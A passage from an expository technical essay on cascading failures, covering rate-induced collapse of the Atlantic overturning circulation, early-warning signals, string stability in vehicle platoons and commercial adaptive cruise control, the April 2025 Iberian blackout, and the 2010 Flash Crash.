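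The same mechanism may matter on a much larger scale. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026), van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra ran a climate model in which carbon dioxide rose from 285 parts per million to about four times that level at three different speeds.

| Rise in CO₂ per year | Length of run | Atlantic overturning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | stable up to 5.5 °C of warming |
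| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | collapse begins at 2.02 °C |
| 5.0 ppm | 175 years | collapse begins at 1.99 °C |

The actual atmospheric CO2 concentration rose by 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025. Any limit on warming that allows the slow run also allows both runs that collapse, so in this model no forbidden set of global temperatures can rule out the collapses without also ruling out the slow run.

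In the slow run, surface and deep waters became lighter at similar rates, and evaporation and retreating sea ice helped the surface water keep sinking. In the fast runs, the surface became lighter sooner than the deep ocean, which stopped the surface water from sinking. The weakened circulation then carried less salt north, which weakened it further.

The result depends on the model's settings. To correct for a bias, van Westen and colleagues added a constant 0.45 million cubic metres of fresh water per second, close to the model's bifurcation at about 0.5 million. When they added 0.18 million, the circulation recovered under a medium-emissions scenario that had made it collapse at 0.45 million. They ran only one simulation at each speed, and they leave open whether warming itself can carry the model across a bifurcation. In a different climate model, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater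 on abruptness and reversibility* found that changes up to 2300 were neither abrupt nor irreversible over centuries, even with added meltwater. The simulations make rate-induced collapse plausible, but they are weak evidence about the critical rate for the real ocean.

### Early-warning signals

A system's fluctuations may show that it is approaching a bifurcation, even if nobody knows its equations. Near a bifurcation, the system takes longer to recover from each small disturbance, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. The effects of successive disturbances then accumulate, so the variance rises and each reading resembles the previous one more closely.

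In the model above, with $\lambda$ fixed, the two resting points merge as $\mu$ falls from 1 to 0. The recovery rate is $2\sqrt\mu$, and with weak noise the variance is roughly inversely proportional to it. At $\mu = 1/4$ the variance has doubled. With the noise level that Ritchie and Sieber use, the standard escape-time formula gives an expected wait of about seven billion time units before noise tips the system. At $\mu = 1/16$ the variance has doubled again, but the expected wait is only about 170 time units. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) describes this as a race against the clock, and shows that the usual signals may appear only very close to the bifurcation.

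The method can miss collapses and raise false alarms. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists three assumptions behind it, each with documented failures: that the system starts at a fixed resting point, that the slowing is visible in the measured quantity, and that the old state ends because it loses stability rather than because of noise. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that researchers can choose measurements, filters and thresholds that fit past collapses well but produce false alarms and miss events when applied to future ones.

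Rate-induced tipping removes the usual reason to expect a warning signal, which is that recovery slows beforehand. In the sliding well, the recovery rate at the resting point is 2 for every fixed $\lambda$. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, variance and autocorrelation may stay flat or fall slightly before such a collapse. A signal is possible if the drift is steady for long enough, because the system then recovers towards its trailing position at rate $2\sqrt{1-r}$, which is 0.63 at $r = 0.9$. Ashwin and colleagues therefore expect the usual early-warning methods to work in such cases.

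For a short ramp, the warning signals, autocorrelation and variance, rise late. Ritchie and Sieber set $\epsilon$ to 1.25, just below the critical 4/3, and added noise, so that about 36% of runs escaped. Autocorrelation had barely begun to rise when the parameter was moving fastest, and variance rose later still. Because escapes were most frequent about 1.5 time units after that moment, Ritchie and Sieber conclude that the signals can still give some forewarning. But they calculated both signals from the probability distribution over all possible runs, whereas an observer has only one run and would have to estimate its variance within that short interval.

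Ritchie and colleagues tested whether the recovery rate predicts collapse in a simplified model of the Atlantic circulation. The freshwater forcing increased for 100 years, stayed high for 300 and decreased over 200. They compared 100 noisy runs that collapsed with 100 that did not. The recovery rate predicted the outcome about as well as a coin flip, and worse once the forcing had ended. An alarm based on it, set to catch 95% of the collapses, also sounded in roughly 80% or more of the harmless runs for most of the simulation. If only one run in 20 collapsed, about 6% of the alarms would be correct.

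They propose measuring the distance to the moving boundary between states that will collapse and states that will recover. In the S-shaped ramp at $\epsilon = 4/3$, this boundary is exactly the line $B = x + 1 + \lambda/3 = 0$. After the first 100 years their indicator was no better than chance either, but by year 400, just before the fresh water began to decrease, it separated the two groups almost perfectly. The salinity of the northern Atlantic did nearly as well with the best threshold for each year, but much worse with one fixed threshold. Calculating the boundary requires the system's equations and the future course of the forcing, but people usually use early-warning signals because they lack an accurate model.

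## Road experiments: disturbances that grow along a line of vehicles

Slow drift develops in one system over time. In a line of vehicles, a disturbance can also grow from one vehicle to the next, and researchers can test this with real cars on a road.

Suppose the first car in a line briefly slows by 0.01 m/s, and each car behind it slows by 1.1 times as much as the car ahead. The 48th follower slows by 0.97 m/s and the 49th by 1.07 m/s. If no car may deviate from the steady speed by more than 1 m/s, the first 48 followers all comply, although the disturbance has grown 97-fold by the 48th.

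### String stability

A line of vehicles is *string stable* if disturbances don't grow as they pass from each vehicle to the one behind. Let the line drive steadily at speed $v^*$ until something disturbs the first vehicle, and let $e_i(t) = v_i(t) - v^*$ be the speed error of vehicle $i$ from then on. The requirement is

$$\max_t |e_i(t)| \le \max_t |e_{i-1}(t)|$$

for every follower $i$, in lines of every length. In other words, the gain from each vehicle to the next must be at most 1. Gain compares two runs, but here we know the undisturbed run beforehand, since everyone drives at $v^*$.

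For followers with linear equations, engineers usually check the response at each frequency. If the speed of the car ahead varies as a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, the follower's speed eventually varies at the same frequency, with the amplitude multiplied by a factor $|G(i\omega)|$. *Adaptive Control of Heterogeneous Platoons with Guaranteed Collision Avoidance* (Pandey, Basu Roy and Baldi, 2025) defines string stability as $|G(i\omega)| \le 1$ at every frequency and for every follower.

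The simplest case is a car that keeps its gap exactly equal to a standstill distance $r$ plus the distance it travels in $h$ seconds. The gap changes at the rate $v_{i-1} - v_i$, so the car's acceleration must be $(v_{i-1} - v_i)/h$. This gives

$$|G(i\omega)| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + h^2\omega^2}},$$

which never exceeds 1. With $h = 1$ second, a speed wave that repeats every ten seconds shrinks by about 15% at each car.

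Real cruise controllers don't hold the gap exactly. A common rule sets the acceleration to

$$k_p\,(d_i - r - h v_i) + k_v\,(v_{i-1} - v_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the gap. The first term corrects the gap and the second matches the speed of the car ahead. For this rule,

$$|G(i\omega)|^2 = \frac{k_v^2\omega^2 + k_p^2}{(k_p - \omega^2)^2 + (hk_p + k_v)^2\omega^2}.$$

The denominator exceeds the numerator by $\omega^2\big(\omega^2 + k_p(h^2k_p + 2hk_v - 2)\big)$. This difference is non-negative at every frequency, however low, exactly when

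$$h^2k_p + 2hk_v \ge 2.$$

*A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis, 2026) gives this frequency condition, which limits the squared error added up over time, and a separate condition for the peak error. With $h = 1$, $k_p = 2$ and $k_v = 0.1$, the left side of the frequency condition is 2.2, so the rule passes, but the peak error can still grow by about 6% from one car to the next.

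### One line and lines of every length

A line with 48 followers has 96 state variables, a gap and a speed for each follower. Requiring every speed to stay within 1 m/s of $v^*$ rules out some of these states, and a barrier certificate could prove that the line never enters them. A line with 49 followers is a different system, with 98 state variables. String stability is a property of lines of every length, so a limit for one fixed line cannot replace it. If each car multiplies the disturbance by 1.1, the disturbance will exceed any limit in a long enough line. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 m/s would allow only 24 more cars.

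A test on one line of cars can't show whether disturbances grow in lines of all lengths, but a proof can, by treating one car at a time. Suppose a car holds its gap exactly and the speed of the car ahead stays within $D$ of $v^*$. If the follower's speed reaches $v^* + D$, its acceleration $(v_{i-1} - v_i)/h$ is at most 0, so its speed can't go higher. The same argument works at $v^* - D$. The states in which every speed lies within $D$ of $v^*$ therefore form an invariant set, however many cars there are. This is a barrier argument, but it has to hold for every $D$ with the same limit at every car, so a single limit of 1 m/s on the last car would not be enough.

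### A jam without a bottleneck

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed that ordinary drivers can produce a jam with nothing in the road to cause it. According to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, a news item in the mathematics magazine Plus, 22 cars drove round a single-lane circuit of 230 metres. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, at a steady 30 km/h. Then a wave formed that travelled backwards round the ring. Some cars almost stopped, and others sped up to 40 km/h to catch up with the car in front. *An accident?* (2008), a news report on the research, attributes the jam to a chain reaction set off by tiny fluctuations.

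*Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) describes a circuit test on flat ground in which a jam emerged after roughly ten minutes of even flow.

A small number of cars on a ring behave like a much longer line, because the wave keeps passing the same drivers. If each car amplifies a small disturbance by a factor of 1.1, one trip past 22 cars multiplies it by about 8, and a second trip by about 8 again. In a straight line of 22 cars, the wave would leave at the back after the first trip.

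Whether a disturbance grows also depends on the number of cars. Tadaki and colleagues later ran a test with identical cars on a 314-metre ring in the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) fitted a model of driver behaviour to Sugiyama's data and found that it also reproduced most of the results from the dome. In the simulation, an initial disturbance dies out when there are few cars on the ring and grows into a lasting stop-and-go wave when there are enough. This change was sharper in the simulation than in the dome, and nobody knows how much the drivers in the dome differed from one another.

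Futility Closet's *Traffic Waves* (2015), a popular account, says Sugiyama asked each driver to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. These accounts mention no collisions and give no measured gaps, so they are weak evidence about how much room remained between cars when the wave was strongest.

### One automated car in the ring

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the ring test with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track and gave one car a controller that they could switch on and off. In their first run, the controller drove the car at a chosen steady speed whenever that was safe, so the car let a gap open ahead and then closed it without braking.

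| Seconds into the run | Automated control | Speed spread (m/s) | Hard braking (events per car per km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | off, wave present | 3.31 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| 126 | 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| 222 | 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| 292 | 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| 347 | 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| 415 | 7.5 m/s | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| 463 | off | 1.44 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

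The speed spread is the standard deviation of speed across all cars. At 8 m/s the automated car was driving faster than the traffic, so it had to brake and the wave returned. After the driver took back control at 463 seconds, the wave reappeared.

This is clean causal evidence, because only one car's behaviour changed while the drivers, cars and track stayed the same. In a second run, a trained human driver halved the spread of speeds by trying to hold the average speed, so the effect doesn't depend on automation. The evidence for higher throughput is weaker. Stern and colleagues report that throughput rose 14.1% in the first run, but the highest flow in that run came after the controller was turned off, and throughput fell 2.5% in a third run with a different controller.

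The instructions to drivers also made waves more likely. The experimenters told them to put an emphasis on catching up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth the traffic themselves. The runs show that drivers instructed this way produce waves and that one car in 21 can damp them, but they don't show how often this happens on ordinary roads.

For safety, the automated car's controller limited its speed according to the gap ahead. At equal speeds, it commanded a stop if the gap was 4.5 metres or less and allowed the full chosen speed only above 6 metres. If the car was closing in at 3 m/s, these limits rose to 7.5 and 15 metres. They are limits on the state, and they worked alongside the part of the controller that damped the wave. The other drivers were told not to hit the car ahead and to steer out of the circle in an emergency, which would have ended the run. The timelines of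 the three runs don't show this happening. Stern and colleagues didn't include gaps in their measures, but gaps can be calculated from the trajectories they published.

### Cruise control on sale

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the gap to the car ahead and adjusts speed automatically. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested it in seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* In over 1,200 miles of driving, a lead car changed speed in set patterns while a test car followed with ACC on. The researchers fitted the common rule above, with an added sensing delay, to each car's data at its shortest and longest following settings. All 14 fitted systems were string unstable.

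These systems are far from meeting the stability condition $h^2k_p + 2hk_v \ge 2$. Even if the delays are ignored, the fitted values give a left side between 0.30 and 0.89.

In a test of the fitted equations, seven identical cars followed a lead car at 50 mph with ACC on its shortest following setting. The lead car slowed quickly to 44 mph, and each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The seventh dropped below 25 mph, where its ACC switches off, and its driver took over. The initial drop of 6 mph had grown to 25 mph, by an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The simulation of this test underestimated the growth; its last car slowed only to just under 34 mph.

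An unstable system can still damp some disturbances. In the fitted equations with delay for the car in this test, a speed wave with a period of about 35 seconds grows by a factor of 1.28 at each car, but waves with periods shorter than about 19 seconds shrink. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that lines of moderate length could damp some disturbances even though the ACC of the electric car tested was string unstable. An unstable system could therefore pass a short test if the disturbance used is one that shrinks.

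Gunter and colleagues report speeds for the eight-car test, which document the wave's growth well, but they do not report the gaps that would show the remaining safety margin. In some of their simulated lines, the gap between two cars falls to zero. They caution that a real car would probably fare better, because the simulation leaves out emergency braking systems.

The eight-car test covers one model on one setting. The conclusion for the other six models depends on equations fitted to a single follower. Gunter and colleagues also didn't compare these systems with human drivers, who may amplify disturbances more. Later experiments disagree about how general the problem is. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) reviews this work and describes one study that found every tested vehicle unstable at every setting, and another that found short time gaps led to instability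 while longer ones promoted stability.

### An open highway

The ring tests led to a much larger trial on the I-24 highway near Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) called this trial, which used 100 automated vehicles, the largest traffic experiment with such vehicles on an open highway up to then. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) describe a part of the trial in which a single vehicle, in one of four lanes, drove differently from the rest. Roadside instruments tracked all the traffic, and the vehicle reduced both speed oscillations and the differences in speed between vehicles.

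This suggests that smoothing can also occur outside closed tracks with instructed drivers. But the automated vehicle's effect is harder to separate from other changes than it was on the ring, because nobody can rerun the same highway traffic without the vehicle, and cars can change lanes or leave. The result also concerns speeds and doesn't establish whether drivers kept safe distances while waves grew.

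### Safe gaps with growing waves

A car can keep a safe distance by braking harder than the car ahead, but this harder braking makes a wave grow. Cars in a stop-and-go wave can satisfy every distance rule, just as two robots can block each other's way without colliding.

Some engineers have nevertheless treated a distance rule as enough to ensure string stability. *Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (Bohara and Farzan, 2023) uses the control barrier function $d - r - hv$, which is at least 0 when the gap $d$ is at least the standstill distance $r$ plus the distance travelled in $h$ seconds at speed $v$. The paper cites earlier work for the claim that any controller that keeps this function at or above 0 ensures string stability.

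The claim is false as stated. Take $r = 5$ metres and $h = 1$ second, and let the leader's speed vary between 19 and 21 m/s. Suppose the follower responds by varying its speed between 15 and 25 m/s in a ten-second cycle, at an average distance of 70 metres. The gap stays between 60 and 80 metres, and the required gap is never more than 30 metres, but the disturbance has grown fivefold. A car that keeps $d - r - hv$ *equal* to 0 is string stable, as shown above, because its gap then determines its speed, whereas the inequality allows a range of speeds at the same gap. The paper's controller steers the margin towards a constant value, which is closer to the case of equality.

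Stronger safety requirements can also ensure string stability. For the common linear rule, Theodosis and colleagues prove that a set of collision-free states is invariant, whatever the car ahead does, if $hk_v \ge 1$ and the set has a suitable shape. That condition also makes $h^2k_p + 2hk_v$ greater than 2, and they show that it implies the condition for the peak error. The 14 commercial systems have fitted values of $hk_v$ between 0.13 and 0.41, all below 1, but this doesn't mean they would crash, because the condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

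### Collisions in a string-stable line

Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger point out in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) that a line of vehicles can damp small disturbances and still be unsafe in hard braking, because braking force is limited.

For example, if each car keeps a gap of 2 metres plus the distance it travels in 0.6 seconds, every disturbance shrinks from car to car as long as the brakes can deliver the deceleration the controller commands. At 30 m/s the gap is 20 metres. If the leader brakes at 9 m/s², it stops after 50 metres. Suppose the car behind is heavier and can brake at only 6 m/s². Even if it brakes fully from the same moment, it needs 75 metres to stop and has only 70. The frequency condition does not rule out this collision because it applies to equations that leave out brake limits.

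### Proving both at once

Recent designs come with proofs of both properties, under different assumptions.

| Design | Information used | Brake limits in the model | Collision proof | Proof about growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | on-board sensors and a wireless link to the car ahead | none | bound on tracking error, at all times | gain at most 1, but only approached over time |
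| Theodosis and colleagues | on-board gap and speeds | none | invariant set | gain 1, plus a term for the starting error |
| Trakas and colleagues | on-board gap and speeds | explicit | invariant range for the spacing error | gain 1, plus an allowance at each car |

Pandey and colleagues allow for cars whose engines differ in unknown ways. Each car follows a computed reference car, and the line of reference cars approaches the ideal behaviour with $|G(i\omega)| = 1/\sqrt{1+h^2\omega^2}$. From the start, a barrier function that goes to infinity at a chosen tracking error keeps each real car close enough to its reference to avoid a collision. The real line becomes string stable only as the error disappears, so a disturbance could still grow until then.

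The proof by Theodosis and colleagues depends on the spacing error $H_i = d_i - r - hv_i$. Their controller uses the acceleration

$$\frac{v_{i-1} - v_i}{h} + \beta\,\chi(v_i)\,\sigma(H_i),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant, $\chi$ is 0 at standstill and at the speed limit and positive in between, and $\sigma$ has the same sign as its argument. The error then changes at the rate $-h\beta\chi(v_i)\sigma(H_i)$, from which the speed of the car ahead has dropped out. Whatever that car does, the error can only shrink towards 0. If the gap is longer than $h$ seconds of travel at the start, it stays longer, which rules out collisions. Because the second term in the acceleration depends on an error that can't grow, what remains is the simple follower with gain 1. One equation therefore gives both the invariant set and the gain bound, for cars with different time gaps and for lines of any length.

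The proof's main weakness is that it sets no limit on how hard the cars can brake. If the leader went from 30 m/s to rest almost at once, a follower with a one-second time gap would have to brake at 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity. The proof also assumes that the car carries out each command immediately. A version for cars that respond with a lag requires the follower to receive the acceleration of the car ahead over a wireless link.

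Trakas and colleagues put the brake limits into the desired gap. When a follower is faster than the car ahead, its gap must include the extra braking distance

$$\frac{v_i^2 - v_{i-1}^2}{2b},$$

where $b$ is the braking that every vehicle can guarantee on the steepest slope and under the worst disturbance. At 20 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s, with $b = 6$ m/s², this adds 25 metres. The controller keeps the spacing error inside a permitted range, called a funnel, and pushes harder as the error nears the edge. If the engine is already at full power, the funnel widens to let the gap grow, which does no harm to safety.

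The bound on growth comes from the same funnel. Because the gap limits the speed, each follower's speed stays within the range of speeds the car ahead has driven so far, apart from a fixed allowance. The allowance is the same for every car and adds up along the line. In the first simulated case it is at least 1.4 m/s per car, so by the seventh follower the total equals the model's whole speed range of 10 m/s. Beyond that point, only the built-in speed limit restricts the followers. This bound is weaker than strict string stability, which allows no such allowance once the line starts from steady driving.

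The sufficient conditions in the safety proof also require long time gaps: more than 4.6 seconds in the first case, and more than 385 seconds, or about 7 km at 18 m/s, in the second, where light and heavy vehicles have very different engines. Trakas and colleagues simulated the second case with a basic time gap of 1.1 seconds. The 20 followers didn't collide, though the smallest gap was 0.3 metres. In simulations with up to 100 followers, the largest departure from the leader's speed hardly changed as they added vehicles. No proof covers either result at such short time gaps.

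## Incident investigations: cascades in power grids and financial markets

Nobody can rerun a national power grid or a stock market with one part changed, as the experimenters did with traffic on the ring, so evidence about full-scale cascades comes mainly from investigations after a failure. These investigations can usually establish which limits were in force and whether the system had crossed any of them when the failure began to spread.

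### Three lines and the single-loss rule

Suppose three power lines share a load of 240 megawatts (MW) equally, and a protection device disconnects any line that carries more than 100 MW. Each line carries 80 MW, within its limit. If a falling tree knocks out one line, the other two must carry 120 MW each, so both disconnect and the whole load loses power.

Grid operators guard against this with the *N−1 criterion*, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element. If $n$ equal lines carry a total load $L$, losing one leaves $L/(n-1)$ on each of the others. The criterion therefore requires

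$$L \le 100\,(n-1).$$

With three lines, the load may not exceed 200 MW, or about 67 MW per line, so 240 MW is forbidden even though no line is overloaded. The operator knows how the load will redistribute after a failure and can calculate the effect from the present load and the number of lines in service. The hazard is therefore an ordinary set of forbidden states, and identifying it doesn't require comparing runs.

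A grid carrying exactly 200 MW satisfies the criterion but can still fail in several ways. If the tree takes out two lines at once, the third has to carry all 200 MW. If it takes out one, the other two can carry 100 MW each, but the same criterion allows a two-line grid to carry only 100 MW in total. The operator now has to remove or reroute half the load before anything else breaks, and the criterion doesn't specify how quickly. The protection devices may also differ from the operator's records. If a technician has set one of the remaining lines to disconnect at 95 MW, it will disconnect when it should have carried 100 MW, leaving the last line with the full 200 MW.

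An engineer can add all of this to the state by including a list of double failures, a timer and the actual setting of every device. Each addition shrinks the permitted set, which costs money because capacity goes unused. The settings are harder to add because the operator may not know them.

### How voltage can spread a failure

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the collapse as the first blackout on the continental grid in which rising voltage caused generators to disconnect and the disconnections raised the voltage further.

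The mechanism differs from that of the three lines. Alternating-current grids carry *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power but absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Lightly loaded lines therefore produce more than they absorb, which raises the voltage.

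According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whereas conventional power stations can absorb more when the voltage rises. One group of plants near Granada was supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. At half the output, it would have absorbed about half as much, whatever the voltage. If the plants disconnected, the voltage would rise both because they no longer absorbed reactive power and because the lines leading from them carried less current.

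Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, gives the permitted range for the 400-kilovolt (kV) network as 375 to 435 kV. Most of Europe uses an upper limit of 420 kV. Newer Spanish plants had to stay connected at 440 kV for at least an hour, but POWER notes that older ones had to stay connected only up to 435 kV. The top of the grid's permitted range was therefore also the voltage above which some generators were allowed to disconnect.

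### From oscillation to collapse

| Time | Event | Voltage on the 400 kV network |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | oscillation, 0.63 cycles per second | 375 to 410 kV |
| 12:19–12:22 | oscillation, about 0.2 cycles per second | 375 to 412 kV |
| 12:30 | both oscillations over | within limits, rising |
| 12:32:57 | transformer near Granada trips, 355 MW lost | there, below 418 kV before and 424 kV after |
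| 12:33:16 | 727 MW lost in Badajoz | within limits beforehand, by Red Eléctrica's estimate |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW lost in several provinces | rising fast |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to lose step with the rest of Europe | still rising |
| 12:33:21 | alternating-current lines to France disconnect | still high in places |
| 12:33:24 | collapse | above 480 kV at one substation a second earlier |

The first oscillation was local to Iberia. Red Eléctrica traces it to a solar plant in Badajoz whose controls had probably malfunctioned. The second was a familiar slow swing between the western and eastern ends of the European grid. Each died away within five minutes, so both would have satisfied a temporal-logic formula that allowed five minutes for a swing to settle.

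Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting transmission lines (ten, by Bialek's count) and cutting exports to France by a total of 1,300 MW. Most of the plants that reduced output for this were solar plants in the south. Because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down, operators also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power.

These measures worked, but they all raised the voltage. More lines carried less current each, and the solar plants absorbed less reactive power because they produced less. Operators began reconnecting the reactors at 12:22, but they had to switch each one by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. They also called up a gas plant in the south, which needed an hour and a half to start.

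The voltage rose steadily from 12:32. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW within a minute. Smaller generators, including rooftop solar panels that operators could neither see nor control, disconnected. Then the transformer near Granada tripped.

### When the limits were crossed

The transmission network was within Spain's limits when that transformer tripped. Bialek likewise reports that transmission voltage was still under 435 kV when the first trips occurred. The evidence is weaker for the trips in Badajoz 19 seconds later, because Red Eléctrica had no fast measurements at those two substations and estimated their voltage from slower readings and from data recorded at another substation.

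One published figure may conflict with the other accounts. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage of the panel's report in which the voltage in Spain exceeds 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds. Since the network was dead by 12:33:27, those 16 seconds must have begun by about 12:33:11, before the Badajoz trips. On the 400 kV network, the figure would mean more than 440 kV. On the 220 kV network, it would mean more than 242 kV, which is still within the 245 kV limit, so the accounts would agree if the figure refers to that network. Either way, the excess began after the Granada trip only if it lasted 16 seconds without a break, which the passage doesn't specify.

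The same passage shows how a limit that applies only after a set time can miss a fast failure. European rules count high voltage as a violation only after it has lasted 30 seconds, so the surge did not count as one in Spain or Portugal. The earlier oscillations did not violate any criterion either.

But whether a voltage is within limits depends on where it is measured. The transformer between a plant and the grid has taps that set the ratio between the two voltages, and these respond with a delay. Red Eléctrica infers that the taps near Granada were still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. If so, the voltage could have been too high on the plant's side while it was within limits on the grid's side. The panel also found that protection at some plants tripped below the required voltage or without the required delay.

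Suppose three plants disconnect at 420, 425 and 430 kV, although the rules require them to stay connected up to 440 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 6 kV. At 418 kV, all three stay connected. A rise of 2 kV trips the first plant, which raises the voltage to 426 kV and trips the second. That raises it to 432 kV and trips the third, and the voltage ends at 438 kV. It passes the grid's limit of 435 kV only after all three plants have disconnected. If the plants' settings had met the rules, the 2 kV rise would have done no harm, so an operator who assumed that they did would have classed 418 kV as safe.

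The voltage at Granada would have crossed a 420 kV limit only after the transformer tripped, 27 seconds before the collapse. An alarm at that limit would have come too late for anyone to switch a reactor by hand, but the limit would have made operators keep more margin all day. According to POWER, the panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. A requirement on reserves constrains the state, so the grid partly needed a better forbidden set.

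### Settled findings and open disputes

The panel and the Spanish government agree on the main mechanism, which Government of Spain (2025) describes as too little capacity to control voltage, side effects from damping the oscillations, and a chain of disconnections, some of them improper. The government's investigators found no evidence of a cyberattack. The grid's inertia, the energy stored in its rotating machines, was not the problem either, since Iberia still lost synchronism with Europe when the panel simulated the event with more inertia.

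Responsibility remains in dispute, and the panel did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica blames power stations that failed to absorb the required reactive power and plants that tripped too early. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the large utilities' association, in response, accuses the grid operator of running the fewest conventional generators of the year and ignoring earlier warnings. In a review paid for by the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, the research institute EPRI adds that damping the repeated oscillations did not remove their cause. All these parties have an interest in the outcome. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) records that Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing after the final report, and Bialek notes that in April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened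 proceedings against both the operator and power companies.

There is evidence for both sides. The government found that the operator had scheduled ten power stations to control voltage, but lost one the evening before and did not replace it for the midday hours. It also found that stations on duty were not regulating voltage as the rules required. Better data might have settled more of the dispute. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout new expert panel report* reports that some Spanish companies had still not supplied information when the panel published its first report in October 2025.

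Red Eléctrica's strongest defence is that the grid only has to survive one loss, or in some cases two, and this time it suffered twelve. That count isn't convincing, because the list, which runs from N−1 to N−12, includes a standing condition, the power stations' failure to absorb reactive power, and ends with a nuclear plant that tripped because the frequency had already collapsed. The single-loss rule exists to stop one loss from causing others, so a trip caused by an earlier trip is evidence against the grid's security. But the voltage was already climbing when the Granada transformer tripped, so nobody has shown that this one loss would have brought down an otherwise steady grid.

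### The crash of 6 May 2010

Cascades also occur in financial markets, where traders and their programs spread them. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

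At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the contracts at first. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 because they were passing the same contracts among themselves.

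Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, analysed transaction records for the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the most active of these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. A monitor that looked for unusual behaviour by those firms, or for unusually large holdings, would therefore have detected little.

Passing contracts round mattered because the selling program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. A simplified model shows the feedback. Let other traders account for 10,000 contracts a minute, and let each contract that the program sells change hands $k$ times within the next minute. If the program sells $s$ contracts in one minute, it sells

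$$s' = 0.09\,(10{,}000 + k\,s)$$

in the next. With $k = 1$, sales settle at about 990 a minute. With $k = 5$ they settle at about 1,640, with $k = 10$ at 9,000, and with $k = 12$ they grow without limit. This is the microphone's loop again, with $0.09k$ as the fraction that returns. The program keeps to its 9% rule every minute in all four cases, so the rule does not limit how much it sells. The real values of $k$ are unknown, and the model says nothing about price.

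The main limit in force was a halt for the whole stock market if the Dow Jones index fell 10% from the previous day's close. The index fell a little over 9%, and even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading at that hour, because the 10% halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

In the futures market, a different safeguard in the exchange's system stopped E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. It does this when the next trades would set off a chain of *stop-loss orders* (instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level) that would carry the price outside a preset range. Like the single-loss rule, this is a limit on a predicted consequence. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

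The timing suggests that the pause helped by giving buyers a moment to return, but we can't observe how 6 May would have gone without it. The pause did not protect individual shares. Many trading firms had their own limits, which switched their systems off when prices moved too far. Each limit was sensible for the firm that set it, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders then traded against placeholder bids as low as a cent, which nobody had expected to be filled. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

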